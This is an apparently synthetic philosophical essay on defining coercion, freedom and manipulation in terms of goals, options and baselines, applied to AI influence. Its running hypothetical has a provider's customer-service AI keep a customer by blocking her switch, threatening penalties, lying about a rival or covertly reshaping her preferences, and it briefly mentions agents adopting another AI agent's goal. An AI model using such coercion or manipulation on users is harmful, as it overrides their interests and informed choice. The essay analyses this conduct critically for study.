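# Coercion, freedom and AI influence: definitions in terms of goals and options

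## Goals, options and six ways to change a choice

Coercion, in its core case, is using a threat to make someone comply. Freedom is harder to define briefly, but many accounts of it concern what a person can do without others closing off her options, and coercion is one of the standard ways of taking it from her. Both concepts belong to moral, political and legal philosophy. Courts need them to decide whether a contract, a plea bargain or a patient's consent is valid, and political theorists need them to determine what a state may do to its citizens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* describes coercion as both a technique that one agent uses on another and a kind of reason why the other acted as she did. Most writers think that coercion reduces its target's freedom and responsibility and that it needs a justification. Few think it is never justified, since hardly any society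 could do without the coercion that police and parents use.

Philosophers wrote about coercion for centuries without defining it carefully. Aquinas, Hobbes and Kant treated it mainly as rulers' power to use or threaten violence, and John Stuart Mill extended it to include the pressure of public opinion. Close work on the definition began in 1969 with an essay by the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who set aside direct force and asked how a threat changes the choice of the person threatened.

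The same questions now arise about software. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on manipulative tactics in language models (the programs behind chatbots), observes that conversational systems increasingly take part in people's decisions. A system that helps someone choose can also change what she chooses.

### Agents, goals and options

An agent is anything that has goals and chooses actions in light of them. Its goals are what it wants, and a worked example can represent them by giving each outcome a score. An option is an action open to the agent together with its consequences, so switching providers without a fee and switching providers with a fee are different options. Influence is any act by one agent that changes what another chooses, believes or wants. Definitions of coercion use both goals and options because a threat changes the consequences of an action, and it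 sways only someone who minds those consequences. Definitions of freedom use both because one can ask how much a person is able to do and how much of that serves her goals.

The vocabulary of goals and options comes from decision theory, the study of choice. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) traces the standard definition of a rational agent to the same field. It is less clear whether the vocabulary fits an AI. According to that paper, a language model that has only learned to imitate human text is not goal-directed, but developers can make it so through further training, and users can do so by writing goals into the prompt. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of AI agents, finds no widely accepted definition of the term and counts a system as goal-directed if it acts as if it were pursuing an objective. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) uses four conditions for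 agency: a boundary between the system and its surroundings, actions that originate in the system, a goal, and outputs that the system adapts to its inputs to pursue that goal. Its example is a thermostat, so even a simple device may qualify as an agent.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, accepts that agency comes in degrees, from a thermostat that pursues a temperature to a chess engine that pursues checkmate and plans many moves ahead. He relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps to describe and predict what it does. His examples include the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in which hundreds of AI agents took up a goal supplied by another AI agent rather than by a human. Ascribing goals in this sense is enough for a discussion of influence and does not imply that the software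 feels anything.

Levine also describes a drone that can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. If its map is wrong, it will set the pizza down in traffic, so beliefs matter as well. An agent's choice depends on its options, its beliefs about them and its goals, and anyone who wants to change the choice can try to change any of these.

### Ana and her provider

Ana has a contract with an internet provider. Staying with the provider scores 6 by her goals, switching to a rival scores 10, and going without a connection scores 4. If nobody interferes, she switches. The provider's customer service AI has the goal of keeping her as a customer. It could do any of the following.

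1. It blocks the switch, for instance by refusing to release her account. This is force: one option is gone, and 6 and 4 remain.
2. It threatens a penalty of 7 for switching, which would leave her with 3.
3. It offers a benefit of 5 for staying, which makes staying worth 11.
4. It deceives her, so that she believes the rival to be worth 2.
5. It works on her goals, perhaps over months of friendly conversation, until staying scores 12.
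6. It persuades her by telling her the truth, which is that a hidden cost makes the rival worth only 5.

The hidden cost exists only in case 6. In the other five the rival really is worth 10 to her.

In all six cases, Ana stays because staying has the highest score among the options she believes she has. A definition based only on her behaviour, or on a lapse in her reasoning from scores to choice, therefore cannot tell the cases apart. Mandava and Millum (2013) point out in *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants* that a person who hands over her wallet at gunpoint may be acting quite rationally. Ana's submission to the penalty is a milder example, since a score of 6 is better than 3.

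The arithmetic is the same for the penalty and the benefit. Switching leads by 4 points, so either one removes the lead if it is greater than 4.

Differences appear when we use Ana's original goals and the true facts to compare what she gets with what she would have got if the AI had left her alone.

| Case | Staying, as Ana sees it | Switching, as Ana sees it | What she gets | What she would have got | Change |
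| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Force | 6 | not possible | 6 | 10 | −4 |
| 2. Threat | 6 | 3 | 6 | 10 | −4 |
| 3. Offer | 11 | 10 | 11 | 10 | +1 |
| 4. Deception | 6 | 2 | 6 | 10 | −4 |
| 5. Change of goals | 12 | 10 | 6 | 10 | −4 |
| 6. Persuasion | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | +1 |

In case 2 she never incurs the penalty, because she stays. Her loss is the better contract she gave up. The gain in case 3 assumes that the provider keeps its word. In case 6 she would have switched expecting 10 and got 5.

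The last column separates the offer and the true warning from everything else, which is roughly where most people would draw a line. This result depends on using the goals Ana had at the start. By the goals she has at the end of case 5, staying gives her 12 and switching would have given 10, so the same contract is a gain of 2 instead of a loss of 4.

One may also distrust the scores themselves. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) objects to representing a person's well-being by a utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a number), because this assumes that every part of her life fits on a single scale and that trading one part against another is unobjectionable. Ana's scores only rank three outcomes of one small decision and record how far apart she puts them. A loss of 4 is a loss by her own judgment and can't be compared with someone else's loss of 4.

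### Telling the six apart

Mandava and Millum, who write about how researchers recruit patients for trials, divide influence into altering a person's options and altering her perception of them. Threats and offers alter options. The robber changes what will happen if his victim keeps her wallet, and a man who offers his friend twenty dollars to wash a car changes what will happen if the friend washes it. A proposal is a threat rather than an offer if it would leave the person who refuses worse off than she would be in some baseline situation used for comparison. For Ana, the natural baseline is the contract as it stood, under which she could leave without a penalty.

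This scheme excludes force, because force does not motivate anyone. It makes an option physically impossible, or moves a person without her choosing, as when one man drags another along the road. A threat leaves the action possible but attaches a penalty to it, so Ana could still defy the AI in case 2 and take her 3. Force and threats are often used together, as when a prison keeps people in with both walls and penalties for escape.

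Software blurs this boundary in its own way. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) cites the philosopher Allen Wood's definition of coercion as limiting a person's acceptable choices to a single one, and applies it to search engines. A search engine could have coercive power over a user who relies on it for her list of options if it hides some results to serve its own objectives. Likewise, an assistant that never mentioned the rival would keep Ana where she is without locking her in or lying to her. Wood's definition also leaves the meaning of "acceptable" largely open, so whether the penalty coerces Ana depends on whether she could accept doing without a connection, at 4.

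A threat and a true warning are easier to confuse than they look. In case 2 and in case 6 alike, the AI tells Ana something true about what switching would cost her. The difference lies in who controls the cost. The rival's hidden charge would be there whatever the provider wanted, whereas the penalty exists because the provider means to keep her and will fall only if the provider imposes it. Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, had a good image for this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes: the coercer intervenes in the victim's "option-network" and takes control of the switches. (If the penalty is a bluff, case 2 is a deception as well as a threat. Ana believes that switching is worth 3 when it is worth 10.)

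Persuasion and deception both work through beliefs. In Mandava and Millum's examples, Elizabeth gets Miguel to join her on a ten-mile run by reminding him that his marathon is a month away, and Bill sells Anne a broken bicycle by telling her that it is in perfect shape. Elizabeth connects a fact with something Miguel already wants. Bill also relies on Anne's reasoning, but he gives her a false belief to reason from. In their third example, which involves no falsehood, a Hare Krishna member gives a passer-by a flower and then asks for a donation. She donates, against her considered preference, because for a moment the wish to return a gift is stronger. Case 5 goes further, because Ana's new preferences last, while the passer-by presumably has her old ones back soon afterwards.

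Manipulation usually means influence that leaves the options open but works by deceiving, bypassing or distorting a person's judgement or goals. Cases 4 and 5 are the candidates here. Usage varies. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, treat manipulation as one kind of persuasion and call the other kind "rational persuasion". They acknowledge that the two are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite sound evidence for exercise and shame the client about his body in the same session. Case 6 may also be partly manipulative. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative dialogues with AI, contrasts persuasion, which openly argues for a position, with the covert pursuit of an objective that the user has no reason to suspect. If Ana takes the provider's AI for a neutral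 adviser, its true statement about the rival has some of that covertness.

### Three tests of a definition

A definition of coercion should classify the clear cases correctly. In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, Scott Anderson compares a gunman who demands a wallet and threatens to shoot with a bookseller who knows how badly a customer wants his first edition of *On Liberty*. The bookseller names an exorbitant price and "threatens" to keep the book if she won't pay. Both men make a demand and attach an unwelcome consequence to refusal, yet almost everyone agrees that only the gunman coerces. A definition that requires only a demand and an unwelcome consequence would count both as coercers, and it would also fail to distinguish Ana's penalty from her benefit. Anderson adds the case of a child with a toy water pistol, who may be as sincere in his threats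 as the gunman but has no power to coerce anybody.

It should also explain what is wrong with coercion, where it is wrong. The size of the loss can't explain this, because a storm that brought down the rival's cables would leave Ana the same 4 points worse off without anyone wronging her. An influencer can also wrong someone who gains. If the AI in case 6 had known of the hidden cost and kept Ana by some unrelated lie, she would have been 1 point better off but still deceived. Honest reasons can do damage as well. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine someone who is persuaded by good arguments to give a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to it. One shortcut is to define coercion as, among other things, a violation of rights. That handles the gunman well, but the explanation then comes from the theory of rights, and coercion itself adds little. The definition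 also makes it unclear how coercion could ever be justified, so it has trouble with a police officer who makes a lawful threat.

The remaining test is whether someone who cannot read minds can use the definition. Nozick's conditions include what the threatened person believes and part of her reason for complying. A judge has to infer these, and so does an AI trying to follow a rule against coercing people. Levine thinks we still need new mathematics to work out how much of an agent's goals and beliefs can be recovered from its behaviour. Ana's one act of staying reveals very little about hers, since it fits all six stories. Anderson would have the observer look instead at the coercer's power, the damage he could do and how likely he is to carry out the threat. The proposed European Union ban on manipulative AI, quoted by El-Sayed and colleagues, covers techniques with "the objective to or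 the effect of" materially distorting behaviour, so a regulator need not prove intent. The regulator must still show that the technique impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision, which is again partly a fact about a mind.

In Ana's example, some cases are easier to detect than others. The block, the penalty and the benefit all leave traces in the provider's systems or contract terms, and an inspector can check a statement about the rival against the rival's real prices. Case 5 is the hardest to detect, because an inspector could read the full log of the AI's conversations with Ana and still not learn that staying once scored 6.

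## Coercion as a threat measured against a baseline

Nozick's 1969 essay, also called *Coercion*, set the terms in which most philosophers have discussed the subject since. He asked when it is true that one agent coerces another into not doing something, and he answered with a list of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives them in a slightly simplified form. With the provider's AI in the coercer's place, it coerces Ana into not switching if and only if:

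1. It aims to keep her from switching.
2. It communicates a claim to her.
3. The claim indicates that if she switches, the AI will bring about a consequence that makes switching less desirable to her than not switching.
4. The claim is credible to her.
5. She does not switch.
6. Part of her reason for not switching is to make that consequence less likely.

The penalty in case 2 meets all six conditions, since Ana believes the AI and stays partly to avoid the charge. Case 1 is force, which Nozick set aside. The AI need not tell Ana anything, and her reasons don't affect the outcome. The lie in case 4 and the true warning in case 6 both fail condition 3, because the AI only describes the rival's service and does not undertake to make it worse. In case 5, the AI attaches no consequence to switching.

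Condition 4 requires only that the threat be credible, so a bluff can coerce as well as a real threat. Under condition 5, coercion must succeed, so if Ana defies the AI and takes her 3, the AI has only tried to coerce her. Most writers agree with Nozick that success is required, but whether an attempt succeeds may depend only on the target's mood. Some therefore reserve "coercion" for the completed act and speak of the "coerciveness" of an attempt. Condition 6 excludes people who comply for some other reason. Maximilian Kiener's entry on coercion in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy* describes a robbery victim who isn't coerced because he thinks the gun is a fake and hands over the money out of pity.

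Nozick also saw that it can be unclear which actions a threat has prevented. For example, if only the rival carries a certain sports channel, has the AI coerced Ana into not watching it? Does the answer depend on whether she had ever thought of watching it? Nozick raised questions like these but did not answer them.

In case 3, the AI will withhold the benefit if Ana switches. The AI brings about this consequence, which leaves switching less desirable than staying, so condition 3, read literally, seems to cover the benefit too.

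### Why a baseline is needed

Every proposal of this kind has the form "I will bring about C if and only if you do A." In case 2, C is charging a penalty and A is switching. In case 3, C is withholding a benefit. The form alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that either a robber or a pharmaceutical company could say "your money or your life."

A proposal gives the recipient two possible outcomes, one if she does A and one if she does not. It is a threat if the outcome she likes less is worse than the baseline, and an offer if it is not. A robber who will hurt a passer-by unless she hands over her valuables is making a threat, because people normally keep their valuables and come to no harm. A travel agent who will provide a holiday only if the customer pays is making an offer, because nobody normally gets a holiday for nothing.

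In case 2, the half Ana likes less is switching with the penalty. This is worth 3 to her, while switching under the original contract is worth 10, so with that contract as the baseline she faces a threat. In case 3, the half she likes less is switching without the benefit, which is worth the same 10 as under the original contract, so she faces an offer. With this baseline, only case 2 counts as coercion.

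Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, draws a quicker test from Nozick, which is whether the recipient would rather move into the situation the proposal creates or stay in the one she was in before. Before the AI spoke, Ana's best option was worth 10. The threat lowers that to 6, so she would like the AI to withdraw it, while the offer raises it to 11, so she is glad of it. The difficulty is deciding what counts as her situation before the proposal.

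### The slave and the addict

Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events." Each of these adjectives can refer to what usually happens or to what ought to happen. The two meanings usually give the same baseline. For example, people are not normally shot for keeping their wallets, and they should not be. In Nozick's best-known example, however, the two meanings give different baselines.

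A slave owner beats his slave every morning, for reasons unrelated to the slave's behaviour. One day he says that he will omit the next beating if and only if the slave performs a disagreeable task. Suppose a day without a beating is worth 10 to the slave, a day with one is worth 0, and doing the task lowers the day's value by 3. A predictive baseline is what would happen if the owner carried on as before, which is 0. Refusing leaves the slave there and complying raises him to 7, so the proposal is a welcome offer. A moral baseline is 10, because nobody should beat or own him. Refusing leaves him 10 below that, so the proposal is a threat. Most people would agree that he acts under a threat.

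Nozick's second example is a problem for using the moral baseline every time. A drug dealer regularly sells an addict his dose for $20, but one day he refuses to sell unless the addict also assaults someone of the dealer's choosing. This looks like a threat, and the predictive baseline, on which the addict gets his dose for the usual price, explains why. The moral baseline doesn't, because the dealer ought not to sell him drugs at all, so refusing leaves the addict no worse off than that baseline. Nozick's solution is to use the baseline the recipient prefers when the two diverge. The slave would prefer the morally required course of events, and the addict would prefer the usual one.

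Zimmerman objects to setting the predictive baseline by what the proposer has done in the past. A highwayman threatens a traveller even if the two have no history. That baseline would also make every price rise a threat, as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt had pointed out. Zimmerman instead asks what the recipient could do for herself if the proposer had made no proposal. If Ana can get the same service elsewhere, a provider that raises its price has made its contract less attractive but has not threatened her.

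### Giving the penalty a history

On a purely predictive baseline, warning someone of a penalty stops counting as a threat once the penalty has been imposed for long enough that people expect it. Suppose Ana's penalty is not new, and she knows that the provider has charged every departing customer 7 for years. The predicted value of switching is then already 3. When the AI reminds her of the charge, refusing to stay leaves her at the baseline, so the reminder does not count as a threat, even though she still gives up the better contract to avoid the same charge. If the AI promises to drop the penalty next year provided she stays until then, the promise even counts as an offer, like the slave owner's.

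The moral baseline depends instead on whether the provider has the right to charge her. If Ana knowingly accepted the penalty in return for a cheap router, she is entitled only to 3. If the provider hid it in the terms or the law forbids it, she is entitled to 10. A penalty can be old or new, and in either case the provider may or may not have the right to charge it, so there are four possibilities.

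| The penalty of 7 | Predicted value of switching | Value she is entitled to | Predictive baseline | Moral baseline | Nozick's rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New, no right to charge it | 10 | 10 | threat | threat | threat |
| Old, no right to charge it | 3 | 10 | no threat | threat | threat |
| New, right to charge it | 10 | 3 | threat | no threat | threat |
| Old, right to charge it | 3 | 3 | no threat | no threat | no threat |

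If the provider has long charged customers a penalty for leaving but has no right to do so, Ana is in the slave's position. If the provider has the right to charge the penalty but only starts doing so when she wants to leave, she is in the addict's position. This could happen if the clause was always in her contract but the provider had never enforced it. Nozick's rule uses whichever baseline Ana would prefer, so the penalty counts as a threat in both cases.

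Michael Gorr asked why Ana's preference should count only when the baselines differ. She would like to leave without paying even if the charge is both old and fair. Gorr therefore let the recipient's preferences determine the baseline in every case, which makes the penalty a threat in all four rows.

This baseline makes threats out of ordinary bills and dismissals. Utilities normally cut off customers who refuse to pay, and employers normally dismiss workers who refuse to work, and most people think this is right. But the customers would no doubt prefer free electricity, and the workers would prefer wages for nothing, so compared with what they prefer, the utility and the employer are both making threats. Gorr tried to prevent such results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he counted only preferences about what the other party might actively do,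 so a shopkeeper who fails to give his goods away threatens nobody. But cutting off a supply and dismissing a worker are both active, so the restriction doesn't seem to exclude them. Gorr also accepted that if Jones strongly disapproves of Smith's television watching and Smith proposes to stop for a fee, Smith's proposal is coercive. It is hard to see how a baseline made only of Ana's wishes could distinguish the penalty from her monthly bill.

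### Wertheimer's two-part test

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) is still the usual starting point for work on the subject. Wertheimer studied how American courts and the common-law tradition handle contracts, plea bargains, blackmail and consent to searches and medical procedures. He concluded that a proposal coerces someone if it both threatens to leave her worse off than she ought to be, often by violating her rights, and leaves her no reasonable choice but to give in.

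What counts as reasonable depends on both the threat and the demand. The threat of a beating may leave someone no choice but to sign a contract, but it doesn't follow that the same threat would leave him no choice but to commit murder. Kiener frames the requirement as whether the victim is entitled to surrender. Someone is not entitled to kill to stop a stranger from trampling his flowers, but he may well be entitled to damage a car to avoid losing an arm.

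If the provider has no right to the penalty, it threatens Ana in Wertheimer's sense. Whether it coerces her is less certain. She might be able to pay, switch and recover the money through a regulator in a fortnight, and then she had a reasonable alternative to staying. Nozick's conditions have no such filter, and any threat that tips the balance is enough. Zimmerman adds a filter of another sort. Let A be the act demanded and T the threatened consequence. The victim must be better off doing A and escaping T than refusing and suffering T, by at least some amount n:

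u(A and not T) − u(not A and T) ≥ n

Here u stands for the victim's own scores. For Ana the difference is 6 − 3 = 3, so the penalty coerces her only if n is 3 or less. The difference is far above n for a man who gives up his money to save his life, and below n for one who gives it up to stop a stranger from tying his shoelaces together. Zimmerman has no clear intuition about someone who hands over $199 to keep ink off his $200 blazer, and doubts that n can be set very precisely.

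Wertheimer's moral baseline is also less definite than it looks. Suppose a stranger comes across a drowning woman and demands an exorbitant sum for an easy rescue. His proposal is a threat if she has a right to be rescued, but a non-coercive offer if he merely ought to be kinder. Blackmail raises the opposite problem, because it can seem coercive even when the threatened act is permissible. For example, someone who threatens to report a real crime unless the criminal enrols in a clinical trial threatens only what he is permitted to do. To handle this case, some defenders of moral accounts add that a proposal is illegitimate if it ties a permissible act to a demand with which it has no proper connection.

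The most serious objection concerns justified coercion. If a state may rightly jail thieves, then its threat to jail them is not a threat to leave them worse off than they ought to be, so the criminal law does not coerce them. Nozick had noticed this consequence, and the legal philosopher William Edmundson later argued for it at length, but it seems wrong to many people. A robber who says "give me the money or I will shoot" and a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" seem to be using the same technique, and we would like to say that the officer is justified in using it.

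One reply is to read "worse off than she ought to be" provisionally. Locking someone up needs a justification, while paying her a reward does not, so a threat of jail can be coercive even when jailing her is justified. Wertheimer accepts justified coercion of this sort. The reply works well for prisons and police officers, but its implications for a fair penalty in a contract are less clear. If taking seven points' worth of Ana's money always needs a justification, her ordinary bills may count as justified coercion too.

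Edmundson accepts the consequence instead. A just law changes what people have to do, but so do hunger and the weather, and he sees no reason to be especially suspicious of laws that forbid only what is wrong anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers that the weather isn't aimed at anyone, while an agent with the power to coerce can use that power against whomever it chooses. A state can use the same police to enforce fair laws or to drive people from their homes, and we have reason to watch that power in either case. I think this is a good argument for a non-moral concept of coercion, though it does not show that the moral one is useless.

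Defenders of moral accounts can point to an employer who says "sleep with me or I will fire you". That employer coerces, while one who says "do your job or I will fire you" does not, and the obvious difference is that only the second demand is legitimate. Defenders also argue that pressure often invalidates consent only if it was wrongful. Mitchell Berman, a legal theorist, doubts that one concept can serve all these purposes. Threatening to break a man's window unless he kills a neighbour is coercion in the sense of wrongful interference, but it would not excuse the killing. On Berman's view, whether the AI wronged Ana and whether her renewed contract binds her are separate questions that may need separate definitions of coercion.

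### Can an offer coerce?

Zimmerman came to the subject through a dispute about wages. The political theorist C. B. Macpherson held that workers without capital are coerced into selling their labour because they have no choice about it. Nozick replied that even a worker who must work or starve chooses voluntarily, provided that everyone else acted within their rights. Zimmerman objected that people who call a wage bargain coercive mean this as a reason for thinking it wrong. On Nozick's view, we would have to settle whether capitalism is just before we could tell whether it coerces, and by then the question of coercion would no longer interest anyone.

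Zimmerman proposes a baseline without moral premises. Someone destitute on an island might be at 1 on her own scale, and an employer might offer her work for a pittance that would bring her to 3. On the mainland she would be at 8. If only the sea keeps her on the island, the employer's offer is not coercive, though it may be exploitative. If he has been preventing people from building boats, Zimmerman compares his offer with the 8 she could have had without his interference, and the offer is coercive. By the same comparison, the slave owner's proposal is coercive, because the owner is the one keeping the slave from a life without beatings.

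One can reply that the employer coerces by stopping the boats and that his offer adds nothing to the coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that the disagreement may be largely verbal, but it still affects what an observer should look at. Suppose the provider's AI first blocks Ana's switch, as in case 1, and then offers her a benefit of 1 for renewing. She goes from 6 to 7 and may even be grateful. Someone who read only the offer would find nothing wrong with it.

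Feinberg counts more proposals as coercive than Zimmerman does. In his example, a lecherous millionaire offers to pay for the treatment that would save a poor woman's child, on condition that she has sex with him. He did not cause the illness or her poverty, and without him the child would die. She is no worse off by either of Zimmerman's comparisons, so on Zimmerman's account the millionaire exploits her but does not coerce her. Feinberg thinks he does coerce her, because he arranges her options so that she must comply or suffer something unacceptable. Feinberg measures coercion by the pressure on a person's will, and needs no baseline. But the example fits badly with his own image of the coercer who takes control of the switches, since the millionaire did not create her predicament.

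The political philosopher Hillel Steiner called proposals that are both threats and offers "throffers." Suppose the AI offers Ana a credit of 2 for staying and announces a penalty of 3 for leaving. With the credit alone, staying is worth 8 and switching 10, so she would switch. With the penalty alone, staying is worth 6 and switching 7, so she would also switch. With both, staying is worth 8 and switching 7, so she stays. The proposal is a threat under the method of splitting a proposal into halves, because refusing leaves her at 7 instead of 10. If the AI raises the credit to 5, staying is worth 11, and she would have stayed without any penalty. The proposal is still a threat by the same method, but she now does better than if the AI had left her alone. Whether it coerces her depends on whether avoiding the penalty was any part of her reason for staying, which is Nozick's condition 6.

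### Coercion as a change in someone's options

Under Wood's test, someone coerces a person by limiting their choices so that only one acceptable choice is left. This test doesn't rely on the distinction between threats and offers. Suppose Ana would accept anything worth 5 or more. At the start, staying and switching are both acceptable. The penalty and the block each leave only staying, so cases 1 and 2 are both coercion. The benefit in case 3 removes no acceptable choice, so it is not coercion. The mother had no acceptable choice before the millionaire appeared, and he adds at most one. He has not coerced her, even if she ends up with only one acceptable choice, because he has not limited her choices.

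*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* uses Wood's definition to distinguish coercion from manipulation. Coercion leaves the victim's capacity to decide intact and relies on it, since the coercer needs her to see that only one choice is left. This may also make coercion more reliable than manipulation for an agent that wants a particular result.

London and Heidari define coercion within a more elaborate model. It builds on the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which assesses people's lives by what they are able to do and be. Their main symbols are these:

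| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| i and j | The person affected, and the agent who influences her |
| b_i | One combination of things that i does and is |
| Q_i | Her freedom: every b_i within reach, given her resources, her characteristics and her society |
| v_i(b_i) | How well b_i serves each of her considered goals, with a separate score for each goal |
| M(Q_i, v_i) | The best lives open to her: every b_i in Q_i that no other member of Q_i beats |
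| θ_i | The minimum of each basic capability, such as health or bodily integrity, to which she is entitled |

One life beats another if it is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one. In coercion, j gets i to choose from a restricted set that j has no independent right to impose. To do this, j either uses force or threatens to replace Q_i with a new set Q_i′ that i regards as worse in some respect. Such an act usually also breaks London and Heidari's general condition on permissible interactions, which requires that for every life in M(Q_i, v_i), the new set contain one that is at least as good for each of i's goals.

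Suppose Ana works from home, so her connection affects goals she cares about, and her options are scored separately on speed and savings. Switching gives her (6, 4), staying (4, 2) and going without (0, 4). Switching beats both of the others, so it is the only member of M. A penalty of 7, taken from savings, changes the scores for switching to (6, −3). Now none of the three options beats another, so M has grown from one member to three. But nothing in the new set is as good as (6, 4) on both counts, so Ana is no freer and the condition correctly fails.

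London and Heidari's example of coercion through software is ransomware, a program that locks a person's files until she pays a fee. Q_i contains the things she could do with her files, and Q_i′ is what remains when she can't open them. The criminal, j, uses the program to make this change, which he has no right to make, so that she will pay. The model covers the locking and the demand together because it includes force as well as threats. The demand would count as an offer to unlock the files if it were measured against a purely predictive baseline that starts after they are locked.

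The clause about rights is important because almost any new charge would meet the "worse in some respect" requirement. London and Heidari also consider firms that control access to job openings and demand sensitive personal information in exchange. Whether this is coercion depends on what a firm may ask for access to its own service, which has to be settled outside the model. London and Heidari are also not entirely consistent about the clause. In a footnote, they say that just prisons coerce their inmates without wronging them, because the prisons have a prior right to restrict them. Under the definition in the main text, that right would mean the prisons do not coerce them.

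The model must also specify the time at which the initial set is taken. If Q_i is what the slave could do on the morning of the proposal, it already contains the daily beating. The owner's proposal adds the possibility of escaping the beating and removes nothing, so under the definition he does not threaten the slave with a worse set. The proposal counts as coercive only if Q_i is taken from before the owner enslaved him, just as the ransomware example takes it from before the criminal locked the files.

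## Coercion as subjection of a person's goals or will

An older view of coercion, which uses no baseline, holds that to coerce someone is to make her act against what she wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aquinas called an act voluntary if it follows the agent's inclination and violent if it goes against it. He described coercion as a necessity that one agent imposes on another, "so that he is not able to do the contrary", and held that nothing could be both absolutely coerced and voluntary. This account fits case 1, in which Ana is inclined to switch and the AI makes switching impossible. It fits case 2 badly, and Aquinas seems to have seen why, since he thought that someone who gives in to a threat of violence out of fear still acts voluntarily. Hobbes took a similar view and held that promises extorted by fear are valid.

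The economist Friedrich Hayek included the coercer's purposes in his definition of coercion. In *The Constitution of Liberty*, he says a person is coerced when someone else controls her circumstances so that, to avoid a greater evil, she must serve the other's ends instead of following a plan of her own. He considers this an evil because it makes a thinking person "a bare tool in the achievement of the ends of another." The number of options matters little to him, and he says a courtier who lives in luxury at his prince's beck and call may be less free than a poor peasant. But Hayek concedes that the coerced person still chooses the lesser evil, which is a problem for any definition based on goals.

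### Complying is what Ana's goals recommend

Suppose we say that one agent coerces another by getting her to act against her goals. Case 2 then goes as follows.

1. With the penalty attached, Ana chooses among 6 for staying, 4 for going without a connection and 3 for switching.
2. She takes the 6.
3. A friend who cared only about Ana's goals would advise her to do the same.
4. Staying is therefore not against her goals, and by this definition the AI has not coerced her.

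Any well-designed threat gives the same result, because it works by making compliance the victim's best option. The definition would therefore apply only to people who comply by mistake. White (2017), in *On the Moral Objection to Coercion*, makes this point against theories that look for a defect in the victim's choice. Threats mainly change a person's reasons, and rational, autonomous people normally respond to changed reasons, as they often have to do in circumstances they dislike.

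The change in Ana's situation does go against her goals, since the threat lowers her best result from 10 to 6. This suggests revising the definition to say that one agent coerces another if, to get her to act in some way, it leaves her worse off by her own goals than she would have been without the interference.

The repaired definition handles a case that no definition based on counting options can. In *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad*, Michael Garnett (2018) imagines a prisoner who has spent so long in jail that she dreads leaving. The warden wants information about a riot and threatens to have her released unless she talks. Release would give her far more options, but the warden is plainly threatening her, because release is the worst outcome by her own goals.

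Hayek revised his own definition in a similar way. He had held that someone who owns the only remaining spring in an oasis can coerce the settlers who depend on it, while a hostess who requires certain dress at her parties coerces nobody. Ronald Hamowy objected with the case of a guest who prizes his social standing but whose dinner jacket is at the cleaners. Hayek replied that a coercer must also leave the victim worse off, in the victim's own view, than if the coercer had not acted. Hamowy answered that the hostess does this too, because the guest would be happier if she had never planned the party. The libertarian Murray Rothbard recounts the exchange in Mises Daily's *F.A. Hayek and the Concept of Coercion* and concludes that only physical violence and threats of it should count as coercion. Hayek's addition also casts doubt on the oasis example, because if the owner's action is selling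 water at a ruinous price, the settlers would be worse off without it.

Among Ana's six cases, the repaired definition covers force, the threat, deception and the change of goals. In each, the AI acts to keep her, and by her original goals she ends up with 6 instead of 10. (Whether to use her original goals in case 5 is a separate problem.) A narrower definition that counted only the best of her real options, whatever she believes, would exclude the lie and the change of goals, because she could still take a contract worth 10. But it would also wrongly exclude bluffs, since switching was worth 10 if the AI never meant to charge the penalty. Garnett makes the same point with a highwayman who, unknown to anyone, would have died of a heart attack if his victim had refused to pay. The victim could have kept his money and his life, but the highwayman still coerced him.

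The size of Ana's loss doesn't show whether she was coerced either. If she defies the AI and is penalized, she gets 3 and loses 7. If she gives in, she loses only 4, but the AI has coerced her only in this second case. Something besides the loss must distinguish coercion, and philosophers have proposed several candidates.

### Pressure on the will

Harry Frankfurt explains coercion by the strength of the victim's desire. On his account, a coercive threat arouses a desire to avoid the penalty so powerful that it moves her whether or not she wants to comply or thinks it reasonable. Frankfurt also requires that she would prefer not to act on this desire, because some offers may be too attractive to refuse and he hesitated to call them coercive. The account gives a literal meaning to "against her will." It also explains why coercion can excuse people, since we don't usually blame someone for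 what she could not help doing.

But it leaves out most victims. Ana compares 6 with 3 and stays, perhaps with some irritation. Even a robbery may not count, because the victim may fully endorse the desire that moves him. White points out that a man who hands over his money to save his life fully endorses his desire to live. He wishes he were not in this situation, but given that he is, he doesn't want to be moved by another desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that few besides Frankfurt have thought that a threat coerces only if it overpowers the will.

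Feinberg does not require the pressure to be irresistible, only strong enough to make the choice unfree. The coercer must also have taken control of the relevant "option-switches", so that the victim cannot both refuse the demand and escape the consequence. In case 2, the AI closes the option of switching without paying a penalty, which was the only option worth 10 to Ana. She can still switch and pay the penalty, or stay and avoid it. Feinberg suggests ways of comparing the pressure of different threats, given what the coercer demands, to arrive at a "total coercive burden". This is useful for judging consent, where we may want to treat a signature given under slight pressure differently from one given in terror.

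The problem is that the victim's fears then determine whether a threat is coercive. If someone has a dire fear of a pat on the back, threatening him with one can be coercion. Some people will accept that result, but control of the switches has its own problem. In White's example, a man at a bar can stop you from sitting there with a dry head either by threatening to pour beer over you if you sit down or by taking the last stool himself. Both acts close the same combined option, but only the threat is coercive, so closing that option can't be what makes the threat coercive.

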